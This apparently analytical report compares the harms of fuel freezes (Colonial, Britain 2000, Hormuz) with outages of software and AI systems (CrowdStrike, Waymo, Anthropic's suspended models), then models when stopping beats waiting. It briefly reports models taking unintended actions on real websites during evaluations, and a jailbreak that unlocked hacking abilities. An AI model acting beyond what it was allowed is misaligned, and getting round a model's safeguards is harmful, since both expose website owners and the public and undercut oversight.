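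The study used daily city prices for regular petrol and a method called difference-in-differences. If the price rises by 10 cents a gallon in cities that depend on the pipeline and by 6 cents in cities that don't, the 6 cents presumably reflects national demand, so the shutdown accounts for the other 4. The study's estimate was also an average rise of 4 cents, or a little over 1% of the price at the time.

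Prices barely rose until the end of the six-day closure, and they stayed higher after the pipeline reopened. Anyone judging the closure by prices at the time would have concluded that it was doing almost no harm.

As with India's districts, the estimate is too low if the harm spread to the places used for comparison, for instance because suppliers diverted fuel from them. Even then, correcting for this seems unlikely to turn 4 cents into a large increase.

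Wholesale markets were calm too. Argus Media's *US spot fuel markets shrug off Colonial outage* contrasts the attack with a leak in 2016 that closed Colonial's petrol line, also for six days. Wholesale prices in New York Harbor jumped in 2016 but not in 2021, partly because the world had an oversupply of fuel in 2021.

McGraw Hill's *Gasoline Pipeline Hack Causes Fuel Shortage on East Coast* (2021) reported that 12% of stations in North Carolina and 8.6% in Virginia had no petrol early in the shutdown. The share in North Carolina later rose to about two-thirds. Senator Josh Hawley put the total at nearly 16,000 stations, roughly a tenth of those in the country. Blount described people fighting in queues and filling rubbish bags with petrol.

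A price study misses most of this harm because a station without fuel sells nothing at any price. Suppose a driver queues for an hour to buy 15 gallons. The extra 4 cents a gallon adds 60 cents to the bill. If the driver would have earned $15 in that hour, the queue cost 25 times as much as the price rise. A driver who misses a hospital appointment because there is no petrol pays nothing extra, so price data don't capture that harm.

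Prices might have reflected more of the harm if stations had raised them until the queues disappeared. But several states had activated laws against price gouging, and a station owner who doubles the price in an emergency also risks losing regular customers. The shortage therefore appeared mostly as queues and dry pumps.

The calm wholesale market suggests that much of the shortage came from drivers topping up, which can empty filling stations while plenty of fuel remains in car tanks. Colonial supplied 45% of the East Coast's fuel, so stations would probably have run short eventually even if drivers had bought as usual. But topping up made the shortage start sooner and had done much of its damage before the pipeline reopened.

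### Britain's fuel blockade in 2000

On 7 September 2000, farmers and lorry drivers angry about fuel tax blocked the Stanlow refinery in north-west England. Over the next few days, the protests spread to most of the country's refineries and large depots. The refineries still had plenty of fuel, but hardly any tankers left them because some drivers were afraid to cross the blockades and others sympathised with the protesters. Motorists rushed to fill up, and by 13 September most filling stations had run dry.

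Within a week, the harm reached services that had no part in the dispute. Hospitals cancelled non-urgent operations, and the government put the National Health Service on red alert. Some schools closed. The Royal Mail warned that it lacked the fuel to maintain deliveries. Shoppers began stocking up on food, and the supermarket chain Sainsbury's told the prime minister that it could run out in days.

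Protesters let some tankers through for the emergency services, and the government reserved certain filling stations for essential users. But hospitals could not run normally on fuel for ambulances alone, because their nurses, cleaners and suppliers filled up at ordinary pumps. Planners can easily miss these workers and suppliers if they protect only the obvious users.

The protests ended on 14 September, but many stations took days longer to refill. Canada's public safety ministry reviewed the crisis in 2005 to learn how essential services depend on one another. In Britain, the protests helped prompt a government review of emergency planning that led to the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. The official accounts describe which services the blockade disrupted much better than they measure the harm. A cancelled operation might inconvenience a patient for a week or leave them seriously worse, and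 there seems to be no good count of either outcome.

Britain's experience also suggests that a complete fuel freeze would be worse than Colonial's six-day shutdown. During that shutdown, the East Coast could still get more than half its fuel from elsewhere, and officials let lorry drivers work longer hours and carry heavier loads. In Britain, nearly all deliveries stopped at once.

### From fuel to fertiliser to food

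The closure of Hormuz lasted long enough for the harm to spread from fuel to other goods. About a fifth of the world's oil and a fifth to a quarter of its liquefied natural gas normally passed through the strait. *Hormuz disruption deepens global economic strain across trade, prices and finance*, an assessment by the United Nations' trade and development body (UNCTAD), reports that daily ship transits fell from around 130 in February to 6 in March.

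Shortly after the closure, Klimek, Baum and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strait Closes*, used a computer model of individual ships to estimate how the harm would grow. Complexity Science Hub's *Prolonged closure of the Strait of Hormuz* summarises their results:

- Up to two weeks would probably do limited economic damage.
- A closure of about a month would noticeably disrupt world shipping.
- Beyond four weeks, the damage would grow faster than the length of the closure.
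- Actual shortages would become likely only after several months.

In the model, the damage speeds up because a late ship occupies a berth that another ship has booked, and the second ship then misses its next cargo. The last forecast seems to fit Europe better than poorer importers such as Sri Lanka, which had to ration fuel.

Fuel freezes also affect food supplies through fertiliser. Factories use natural gas to make ammonia and then urea, the most common nitrogen fertiliser. When gas is scarce they make less urea, so farmers pay more for it or use less, and smaller harvests push up food prices. The Gulf also exports fertiliser, and UNCTAD estimated in March that about a third of the world's seaborne fertiliser trade passed through the strait. Urea prices in the Middle East were 75 to 108% above their pre-war level when the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published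 *The Clock Is Ticking*.

The timing made this worse. Farmers in the northern hemisphere apply most of their fertiliser in March and April, according to the Leibniz Association's *Not just an energy shock* (2026). A crop that goes without fertiliser in spring can't make up all the lost growth in summer, whereas a motorist who can't buy petrol can usually postpone the trip.

Some of the countries most exposed were already short of food. Sudan gets 54% of its fertiliser by sea from the Gulf, and Global Issues' *Full Effects of Strait of Hormuz Disruption May Not Be Felt* (2026) warned in July that the worst might come in the second half of the year. Global Issues' *Food and Transport Costs through Strait of Hormuz Remain High* (2026) reports that UNCTAD counted 61 vulnerable economies facing higher prices for both imported oil and cereals.

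Even a short period of expensive food can do lasting harm to children. UN News' *Strait of Hormuz* (2026) cites an estimate that a 5% rise in real food prices increases the risk of wasting (dangerously low weight for height) by 15% among poor children and by 26% among children of poor, landless rural families.

The harm also spread through the financial system. UNCTAD found that investors had pulled money out of developing countries, which weakened those countries' currencies and made imported fuel and food even more expensive. Their governments had to pay more to borrow just when they needed to limit the damage.

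### How the Kiel Institute estimated the losses

The Kiel Institute for the World Economy in Germany used a model called KITE to estimate what a full closure would cost each country. The model represents the world as national industries that buy from one another, and calculates the prices and incomes that would result from a disruption to trade.

Pokhrel (2026), in *How a Strait of Hormuz Closure Would Affect Austria*, explains the method and uses a simpler version of it. The model treats the closure as a higher cost of delivering Gulf energy, as though part of each cargo were lost on the way. In Pokhrel's version, the worst-affected exporters must ship ten barrels for one to arrive. For the short run, Pokhrel also cuts buyers' ability to switch suppliers to a quarter of its long-run level. If a price rise would eventually lead buyers to move 40% of their orders elsewhere, they move only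 about 10% at first.

Kiel assumed a more complete closure and added bottlenecks to its model. A fertiliser factory that loses half its gas can't use extra labour to replace the gas it needs to make urea, but in an ordinary trade model it can partly make up for the loss by using more of something else. In Kiel's model, a shortage of one vital input restricts production much more severely, and this in turn affects food.

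The two versions give very different results for some countries. These are the estimated short-run changes in real income, meaning what people can afford after price changes:

| | Kiel, with bottlenecks | Pokhrel, without |
|---|---|---|
| India | −1.9% | −0.24% |
| South Korea | −1.5% | −1.03% |
| European Union | −0.40% | −0.25% |
| United States | −0.07% | About zero |

India's estimated loss is about eight times larger in Kiel's version than in Pokhrel's, while South Korea's is only about one and a half times larger. The likely reason is that Kiel expected food prices in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka to rise by 10 to 15%, while Pokhrel's figure for India was 2 to 3%. Both versions count the harm from higher energy prices, but only Kiel's gives much weight to the effect of fertiliser on food prices.

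The Kiel Institute put the largest losses at 5.6% for Zambia and 3.9% for Sri Lanka. Hinz, Mahlkow and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The cost of closing the Strait of Hormuz* that losses in South Asia and Africa would be 10 to 20 times those in the United States. Some exporters would gain, and Pokhrel estimated that Norway's real income would rise by 1.82%. A world average therefore greatly understates the losses of poor importers.

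All these figures come from models, and Pokhrel warns that they are not forecasts. Business Today's *Not just oil* (2026) points out that Kiel's figures also leave out panic buying and financial speculation. Panic buying probably caused much of the harm at Colonial, so short-run losses could be higher than Kiel's figures.

### How the early projections compare with late 2026

The agreement to reopen the strait did not restore normal shipping. By September the United States and Iran were in a stalemate, and Tan (2026), in *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists*, counted only a dozen commodity ships crossing in a weekend. That count excludes tankers that turn off their transponders, which broadcast a ship's position.

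*Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles* (Schuler, 2026) gives a fuller count that includes many of those hidden crossings. Traffic in mid-November was still about 65% below its pre-war level, and ships reported seven attacks on tankers in the latest reporting period. On 3 December, EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026) reported that visible traffic had almost vanished, but cited an estimate that 10 to 12 million barrels of oil a day were still getting through. That is a little over half the pre-war flow.

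Oil exports have recovered much more than ship traffic. Gulf countries exported 15 million barrels of crude a day in October, 82% of the pre-war amount, partly by using pipelines that avoid the strait. The International Energy Agency had expected a global oil shortage in the last quarter of 2026 but now expects a surplus of 1.7 million barrels a day. The main North Sea crude price fell from a peak of $136 a barrel in October to about $93 in mid-November.

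Ready-to-use fuel remains scarce. Exports of refined products and liquefied petroleum gas, which many households cook with, are still about half their pre-war level. Diesel in Europe costs nearly $180 a barrel, 77% more than before the war. A lorry driver or farmer would see much less of a recovery than the crude price suggests.

World food prices have risen far less than the most pessimistic projections. The International Chamber of Commerce commissioned the study described in its *Prolonged Hormuz shock could push cereal prices up by more than 80%*. Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Food Prices Extend Monthly Fall in November* (2026) reports that the United Nations' food price index was only 5.4% higher in November than a year earlier and had fallen for two months. Cheaper cereals contributed to the latest fall. An 80% rise in cereal prices would almost certainly have raised the whole index by much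 more than 5.4%.

Kiel's estimate of a 2.9% rise in food prices looks closer, but the match doesn't prove much. Kiel compared food prices with and without the closure, while the index compares one November with the previous one and includes the effects of weather and everything else. The index also tracks international prices, so it doesn't show whether a family in Sri Lanka is paying 10 or 15% more.

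The food projections may also come true later than expected. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO, 2026) says that expensive fertiliser and fuel are affecting farmers' decisions about planting wheat. If they plant less this winter, the loss will appear in the 2027 harvest.

It is also too early to check UNCTAD's economic projections. In its second assessment, UNCTAD expected growth in world goods trade to slow from 4.7% in 2025 to between 1.5% and 2.5% in 2026, and world economic growth to slow from 2.9% to 2.6%. Full-year figures are months away and will include the effects of other events.

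### Days, weeks and months

| | Colonial, six days | Britain, about a week | Hormuz, first weeks | Hormuz, after eight months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow lost | 45% of East Coast fuel | Nearly all deliveries from depots | About 95% of ship transits | 18% of Gulf crude exports, about half of refined products |
| Fuel prices | Up 4 cents a gallon | Mostly queues and dry pumps | Crude above $90 a barrel | Crude about $93 after a $136 peak, European diesel up 77% |
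| Fuel shortages | Nearly 16,000 dry stations | Most stations dry | Record release of emergency stocks | Diesel and cooking gas still short |
| Food | No major shortage | Panic buying in shops | Fertiliser missed spring planting | World prices up 5.4% in a year |

These freezes differ too much in size to show exactly how harm grows with time. Colonial served one region of a rich country, while Hormuz supplied much of Asia. But the table shows that the best measure of harm changes as a freeze goes on.

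In the first days of a fuel freeze, the number of dry stations and cancelled operations is a much better measure of harm than the price of fuel. A filling station holds only enough stock for a few days, or a few hours if everyone tops up. Britain had a national emergency within a week even though its refineries were full, because the blockade stopped deliveries to filling stations.

The Hormuz freeze was much larger, but most of the people who depended on the strait lived further from it. Tankers that had left the Gulf before the war kept arriving for weeks, and governments could release emergency stocks, so the harm in rich countries was mainly higher prices. Poorer importers had smaller stocks and less money to bid for the remaining cargoes, so they had to ration sooner.

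Over months, some harms can ease while others grow. Exporters found other routes and the price of crude fell, much as Irish shoppers learned to manage without banks, but the effects of the missed fertiliser were still reaching harvests. An operator deciding whether to extend a fuel freeze by another month would therefore need to know which tasks farmers, hospitals and others can't put off beyond that month.

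## What happened when AI and software systems stopped at once

A filling station can sell the fuel in its tanks for a while after deliveries stop, but most software has no such reserve. When a hospital's computers crash, doctors immediately lose access to the patient records on them and have to work from paper and memory. Companies also run many copies of the same program, so one fault can stop every copy within minutes, including the spares.

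In July 2024, an accident stopped millions of Windows computers at once. In December 2025, a safety precaution left driverless taxis standing at junctions across San Francisco. In June 2026, a government order led an AI developer to take two models offline worldwide.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update

The security company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that monitors a company's computers for signs of attack. Attackers change their methods quickly, so CrowdStrike often sends Falcon small updates that describe what to look for. On 19 July 2024, one of these updates crashed computers running Falcon.

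CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the 20 input fields Falcon expected and the 21 the update provided. When Falcon tried to read the extra value, it read past the end of its list. Falcon runs in the core of Windows, where an error like this crashes the whole computer, not just one program.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. Computers that had already crashed loaded the faulty file each time they restarted, and usually crashed again before they could download the correction. Someone had to repair each affected computer by hand (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025, *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*). A technician typically started the machine in a stripped-down mode and deleted the file. If the disk was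 encrypted, the technician first had to find its recovery key.

If each repair takes 10 minutes, a company with 5,000 crashed computers and 20 technicians needs about 42 hours of work from each technician, or more than five eight-hour shifts. Its restart time depends almost entirely on how many technicians it has. If CrowdStrike had found the error an hour sooner, fewer computers would have crashed, but each repair would have taken just as long.

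The CrowdStrike crash was hard to reverse because it cut the connection the company would have used to send the repair. An off switch for a large number of machines should leave them able to receive the command to restart.

CrowdStrike could also have sent the update to 1% of its customers' computers and waited an hour. The crashes would have shown up before the other 99% received it. The company has since begun releasing such updates in stages. When an update covers a new kind of attack, waiting leaves computers unprotected for longer, but an hour's delay would rarely have done as much harm as this crash did.

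### What the outage cost

Five days after the crash, the insurance firm Parametrix estimated in *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) that the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had direct losses of $5.4 billion, excluding Microsoft. About a quarter of the companies were affected.

The losses were uneven. Health care lost $1.94 billion and banking $1.15 billion, together 57% of the total, although the two sectors earn only 20% of the Fortune 500's revenue. Six airlines lost about $143 million each, while the 130 manufacturers in the Fortune 500 lost only $36 million combined. Parametrix also found that companies relying on physical computers recovered more slowly than those using cloud systems, which would be consistent with somebody having to visit each machine.

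Parametrix expected insurance to cover no more than 10 to 20% of the loss, because many policies had low limits and required companies to bear a large first share. CyberCube estimated insured losses across the whole market at between $400 million and $1.5 billion, according to CIO Dive. Gorelick (2024) reports that CyberCube and the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter also expected most of the damage to be uninsured.

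These were quick estimates, and Parametrix sells insurance against this kind of outage. They also measure second-order harm poorly. For example, the $5.4 billion includes an airline's refund for a cancelled flight but not the harm to a passenger who missed a funeral because of the cancellation.

Tully and colleagues came closer to measuring what happened to patients. Their team was already scanning hospitals' internet addresses to detect ransomware attacks, and some of its members had studied the one in San Diego. Every three hours, a program checked how many of each hospital's systems responded. The researchers recorded an outage when that number fell far below the hospital's normal level, based on the previous two weeks. A separate scan tested the connections that let outside software read patient records.

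The scans showed disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. The record connections failed 128 times that day, compared with an average of 6 a day in the two weeks before. The researchers looked up what 1,098 of the disrupted services did. They judged that 239 of them, including fetal monitors, medical scans and the portals staff use to read records, directly affected patients. Another 169, such as staff rotas, helped run the hospital. More than half were irrelevant to care or impossible to identify.

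Half of the affected organisations had their record connections back within about five hours. Of the hospitals that the address scans picked up, 58% recovered within six hours, but 8% took more than two days. A hospital may cope well with a short outage by postponing routine work for an afternoon, but may cope badly if the outage lasts for days, because the postponed patients start to compete with new ones.

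A scan from outside can't show whether doctors worked around the problem, and the study has no data on patient harm. All the hospitals used Epic's records software, so they may not be typical. The researchers also did not confirm that CrowdStrike caused each failure, and a separate Microsoft cloud outage that began the evening before could account for some of them. CrowdStrike probably caused most of the increase, but 759 is better read as the number of hospitals disrupted that day than as the number disrupted by Falcon.

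Nobody ordered this freeze and it averted no danger, so nothing offset the harm. That harm gives a rough idea of how serious a danger would have to be to justify deliberately stopping widely used software.

### Waymo's cars wait for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had about 1,000 driverless taxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

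Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. If the software is uncertain, the car sends a request to a remote worker and waits for confirmation that it can go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that these checks were adopted early on, when the company had far fewer cars. The checks had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but they sent requests faster than staff could answer them.

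A small increase in requests can cause a long queue. Suppose 20 remote workers can each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. If the cars send 30 a minute, every car gets a prompt reply. If a blackout raises this to 50, the queue grows by 10 cars a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait seven and a half minutes. The waiting cars also hold up traffic, which may leave other cars needing help.

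Waymo (2026) told California's transport regulator that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. Requests surged at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and in over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. Some of those stops had ordinary causes, such as traffic jams.

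The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reported that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. That figure seems to be the number of stops rather than cars, since Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the city.

### What the city recorded

SFCTA counted at least 63 cars that staff had to retrieve by hand. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's emergency services, gives a maximum of 64. It also lists 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday.

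In three of them, Waymo cars got in the way of the fire department:

- Firefighters going to the burning substation had to move a car so that other crews could get in.
- A disabled car stopped an ambulance on its way to a call, and it arrived 40 minutes late.
- A car blocked an extra crew on its way to a fire in Chinatown. The first crew had already arrived.

The substation incident happened at about 2:20 p.m., well before requests surged, so the queue can't explain everything that went wrong.

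During San Francisco's power outages, emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were already handling 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. The mayor eventually texted the locations of blocked streets to Waymo's co-chief executive, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

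Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, so the freeze seems to have been worst for other road users after the suspension. Suspending the service prevented new trips but left the cars in the street, and each still had to park or drive back through traffic.

SFMTA concedes that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. Its staff were too busy to record everything, so the true number of incidents was probably higher. The record doesn't show how the late ambulance affected the patient.

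### Safe for one car, unsafe for a fleet

A single car that stops when unsure does little harm, because other drivers can usually get round it and a remote worker soon answers, so Waymo's precaution was sensible for a small fleet. But when many cars stop in the same part of a city, they block the roads and overwhelm the staff who could get them moving again. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if staff treat each car as a separate problem.

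The blackout shows that whether stopping is safe can depend on how many machines stop together, which a test of one car would never reveal. People who favour stopping first overlook this when they assume that the stopped state is safe. A better default would have been for the cars to pull over to the kerb. This is similar to using a safe handover as the baseline for an impact penalty. Pulling over also has limits, because there may not be enough kerb space for a thousand cars.

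Companies that run many copies of an AI agent could have the same problem. Having each agent pause and ask a person whenever it is unsure works as long as the agents are unsure at different times. A change that makes all of them unsure at once, such as a new invoice format, could leave thousands of payments waiting for a few employees.

William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that the cars could have avoided the jams by crossing without a human check. This would have removed the queue, but it might also have caused collisions, because the cars asked for checks when they were unsure. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wanted companies to have backup remote staff for large failures (Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*). In the invented example, 30 workers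 could have answered all 50 requests a minute with some capacity to spare, but somebody would have to pay the extra ten to be available on ordinary days.

Waymo chose mainly to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there need less confirmation. An alert also warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. The company gave its emergency hotline staff more training and began ranking problems by urgency. At a city hearing in March 2026, it declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote workers it had per car, so outsiders can't judge how large a surge it could handle now.

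California adopted new autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* explains that companies must respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds, and that local officials can order driverless cars out of an emergency zone. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026). The city had also asked for emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and for joint exercises to test them.

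### More robotaxi stalls in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, 2026). Some cars stalled on elevated roads and trapped passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). Police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other vehicles rear-ending stalled cars.

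TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) appeared while the cause was still under investigation. Analysts cited in the article suggested that a communications or software fault had triggered a "safe stop" in each car, and that the mechanism might not have allowed for so many cars stopping at once. If they were right, Baidu made much the same mistake as Waymo. But on an elevated road, even one car stopping in a traffic lane is dangerous, because the passengers can't easily walk away and the traffic behind may be moving fast.

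A few weeks later, China suspended new permits for driverless cars nationwide. Companies could not add cars, start new tests or enter more cities, but the order did not take existing fleets off the road. This was a good use of a partial restriction, because it limited the size of any future freeze without cutting off current passengers.

In another disruption in San Francisco on 4 July, dozens of Waymo cars stalled in gridlock after a fireworks show, and crews towed several that had run out of battery (Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). The fix for dark traffic lights did not help cars with flat batteries. Each of these events had a different trigger, so a company that fixes only the cause of the latest failure will probably be unprepared for the next.

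Waymo had more warning on 18 November, when heavy rain flooded streets in the Bay Area. The company tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026). Several cars still got stuck and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Having fewer cars on the road must have limited how many could stall, but a flood and a blackout are too different for a comparison to show how much the early reduction helped.

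### Two AI models go offline

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order used export controls, but it also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company said it had no choice but to disable both models for everyone.

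To obey without a full shutdown, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of each user, including every employee of its business customers. It presumably had no way to check this on a Friday evening. A restriction meant for only some users becomes a complete shutdown if the operator can't tell which users it covers. Lieu later used the case to argue for the AI Kill Switch Act.

Anthropic said the government's letter contained no details of the danger. Officials had told the company that they acted after learning of a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards to stop ordinary users from using its hacking abilities. The government feared that hostile users could gain access to those abilities.

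Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and unlocked the abilities in only one instance. It believed the same technique would work on other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the order did not cover. It also argued that applying this standard to every company would halt almost all new releases. If Anthropic was right about the other models, an attacker could have switched to one of them, and the stop prevented very little. But the company had an interest in saying so, and the government did not publish the evidence that would settle the question.

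### What customers lost

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) collected reactions four days into the suspension. Companies had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their software and test their defences. Camille Stewart Gloster, a security consultant and former White House official, said companies were losing some of the short time they had to prepare before attackers got similar tools. More than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, signed a letter asking the government to lift the ban. They wrote that it had "taken the best models away from defenders".

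These are losses of time and opportunity, which the customers did not quantify. The second-order harm is even harder to estimate. If a company would have used Mythos to find a flaw on 15 June but instead found it in July, its own customers were exposed for longer. They were harmed only if an attacker used the flaw in the meantime, and they may never learn that the suspension contributed.

The signatories also wanted the models back, so they had reason to stress the harm. Josh Kamdjou, who runs an email security company, thought this restriction was probably unnecessary, but that future models might be dangerous enough to justify one.

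Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, including Claude Opus 4.8, which had been its best widely available model until shortly before. This probably prevented most of the disruption, because customers who had built something on Fable 5 could go back to a model they already knew, though it might do the job less well. Leaving the older models on was also fairly safe, since they had weaker forms of the dangerous abilities that prompted the order. They would have been a poor fallback for some other faults, such as tampering with the training data that all of Anthropic's models share.

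The models came back in stages. In late June, the government let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and that by 1 July both models were available again to their previous users. Anthropic agreed to let the government test future models before release, and said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

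Such a scale might have helped in June. The government and the company disagreed mainly about whether the jailbreak was serious enough to justify a stop, and had no agreed way to decide. They took 19 days to restore models that were technically ready to run the whole time. The time it takes to restart an AI model may therefore depend more on who has to approve it than on any repair.

Anthropic's other large stop of the year was different because it interrupted the company's own work. In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. Customers could still use its models, and the owners of those websites were better off. Because few outsiders depended on the tests, a false alarm would have done little harm beyond delaying research, so the company could suspend access for every test first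 and work out afterwards which ones were safe.

### How far essential services depend on AI models

The June suspension provides very little evidence about what would happen if a developer had to stop all its models at once. The two suspended models were new, and anyone who needed a fallback had the older ones. None of the customers in Bloomberg Government's account described a hospital, bank or utility that had to stop work, but the account was about security and technology companies.

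The number of users is also a poor guide to the harm a shutdown would cause, because some users depend on a system far more than others. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to the model the government wanted it to recall. Someone who uses it to tidy up emails can do without it for a month, but a hospital that has replaced its night-time receptionists with it may struggle within an hour.

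The government's handling of the restart hints at some dependence. In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, but in June some agencies were among the first to get Mythos back. This suggests that officials thought the model was useful enough to make an exception, though it does not show that any agency had been unable to function without it.

Dependence on AI models is also harder to observe than dependence on ordinary hospital computers. Tully and colleagues could detect a crashed server because it stopped responding to their scans, but they warn that services in the cloud or behind a firewall are harder to see. A hospital's booking system might still respond normally to scans while the AI model that reads its requests is offline.

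Organisations may not know which systems they depend on. Before July 2024, few airline managers would have listed a security program among the things their flights needed. San Francisco's fire department had never chosen to rely on Waymo's remote workers, but for one evening its crews could not get through until someone answered the phone. To find such dependencies before a freeze, a hospital or bank would have to ask its suppliers which models they use and what they would do if those models stopped.

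## When stopping costs less than waiting

A hospital that knows which AI models it depends on can estimate what it would lose if one of them stopped. The operator of a suspect system needs such estimates from everyone who depends on the system. If the operator also has a rough idea of how likely the danger is, and how much damage it would do while staff investigate, they can work out whether to stop now or wait with fairly simple arithmetic.

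### The break-even point

Suppose a company that handles payments for clinics sees signs of an intruder in its system. Its staff can find out for certain, but the check takes a day. The company needs three numbers:

- p, the chance that the danger is real
- C, the cost of a full stop to everyone, including the clinics that go unpaid
- h, the harm a real intruder would do during the day of checking

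If the company stops now, the cost is C whatever the check finds. If it waits and there is no intruder, the cost is nothing. If it waits and there is one, it suffers h and then has to stop anyway, which costs h + C. Waiting therefore costs p(h + C) on average, and stopping is cheaper when

p > C / (h + C)

If C is $2 million and h is $10 million, the threshold is 2/12, or about 17%. At a 20% chance of an intruder, waiting costs $2.4 million on average and stopping costs $2 million. The company should stop, even though four out of five such stops will be false alarms.

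The formula can't be applied without both costs. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) includes test questions in which an AI model is asked whether to intervene but isn't told one of the costs. The correct answer is to give a probability, point out the missing cost and make no decision. An operator doesn't have that option, because the system keeps running while the decision is pending.

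Rough ranges can be enough to make the decision. If C is between $1 million and $4 million, and h is between $5 million and $20 million, the threshold is between 5% and 44%. The company should then stop at 60% and wait at 2%. The record of past freezes helps to estimate C, but is much less useful for estimating h.

### Adding a partial stop

The company could also block large transfers during the check and let the rest through. Suppose this costs $0.3 million and prevents 80% of the harm h. If the intruder is real, the company still suffers the remaining $2 million and then pays $2 million for the full stop. The average cost is 0.3 + 4p, in millions of dollars.

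| Chance the danger is real | Wait | Partial stop | Full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.24 million | $0.38 million | $2 million |
| 10% | $1.2 million | $0.7 million | $2 million |
| 30% | $3.6 million | $1.5 million | $2 million |
| 60% | $7.2 million | $2.7 million | $2 million |

Waiting is best below about 4%, the partial stop is best from there to about 42%, and the full stop is best above that. The partial stop therefore raises the threshold for a full stop from 17% to 42%. At 20%, a company with only an on/off switch would shut down at a cost of $2 million, whereas blocking large transfers would have cost $1.1 million on average.

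At this price, the partial stop only has to prevent more than 18% of the harm to be the best choice for at least some probabilities, but someone has to build it beforehand. Axios describes a Salesforce product that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, one AI agent or a whole company account.

### What moves the thresholds

Permanent harm counts for more, whether it comes from stopping or from waiting. If the intruder could steal records irrecoverably, h might be $98 million instead of $10 million. The full-stop threshold then falls to 2%, or to about 8% if the partial stop is available. But if an unannounced stop would close some clinics permanently, C might be $10 million. With the original h and no partial stop, the threshold then rises to 50%. People who favour stopping first tend to count only the permanent harm that a stop prevents.

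A longer stop raises the threshold less than one might expect. If the danger is real, the company will have to stop sooner or later, so it pays for that stop either way. The threshold therefore depends on F, the cost of an unnecessary stop, and becomes F / (h + F). A company that can restart within hours of an all-clear might have an F of $0.5 million and a threshold of 5%. If restarting takes weeks of negotiation, as it did for Anthropic's two models, F might be $6 million and the threshold 38%. Making restarts quicker is one way to make early stops affordable.

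Waiting can also change the cost of the later stop. Suppose an unannounced stop costs $20 million, but a day's warning would let the clinics arrange loans and cut that to $5 million. Waiting is then better even if the intruder is certainly there, because the total cost, including the harm done during that day, is $15 million. This is the strongest argument for keeping a system running for a while, but it depends on the warning not helping the intruder and on h staying small for the day.

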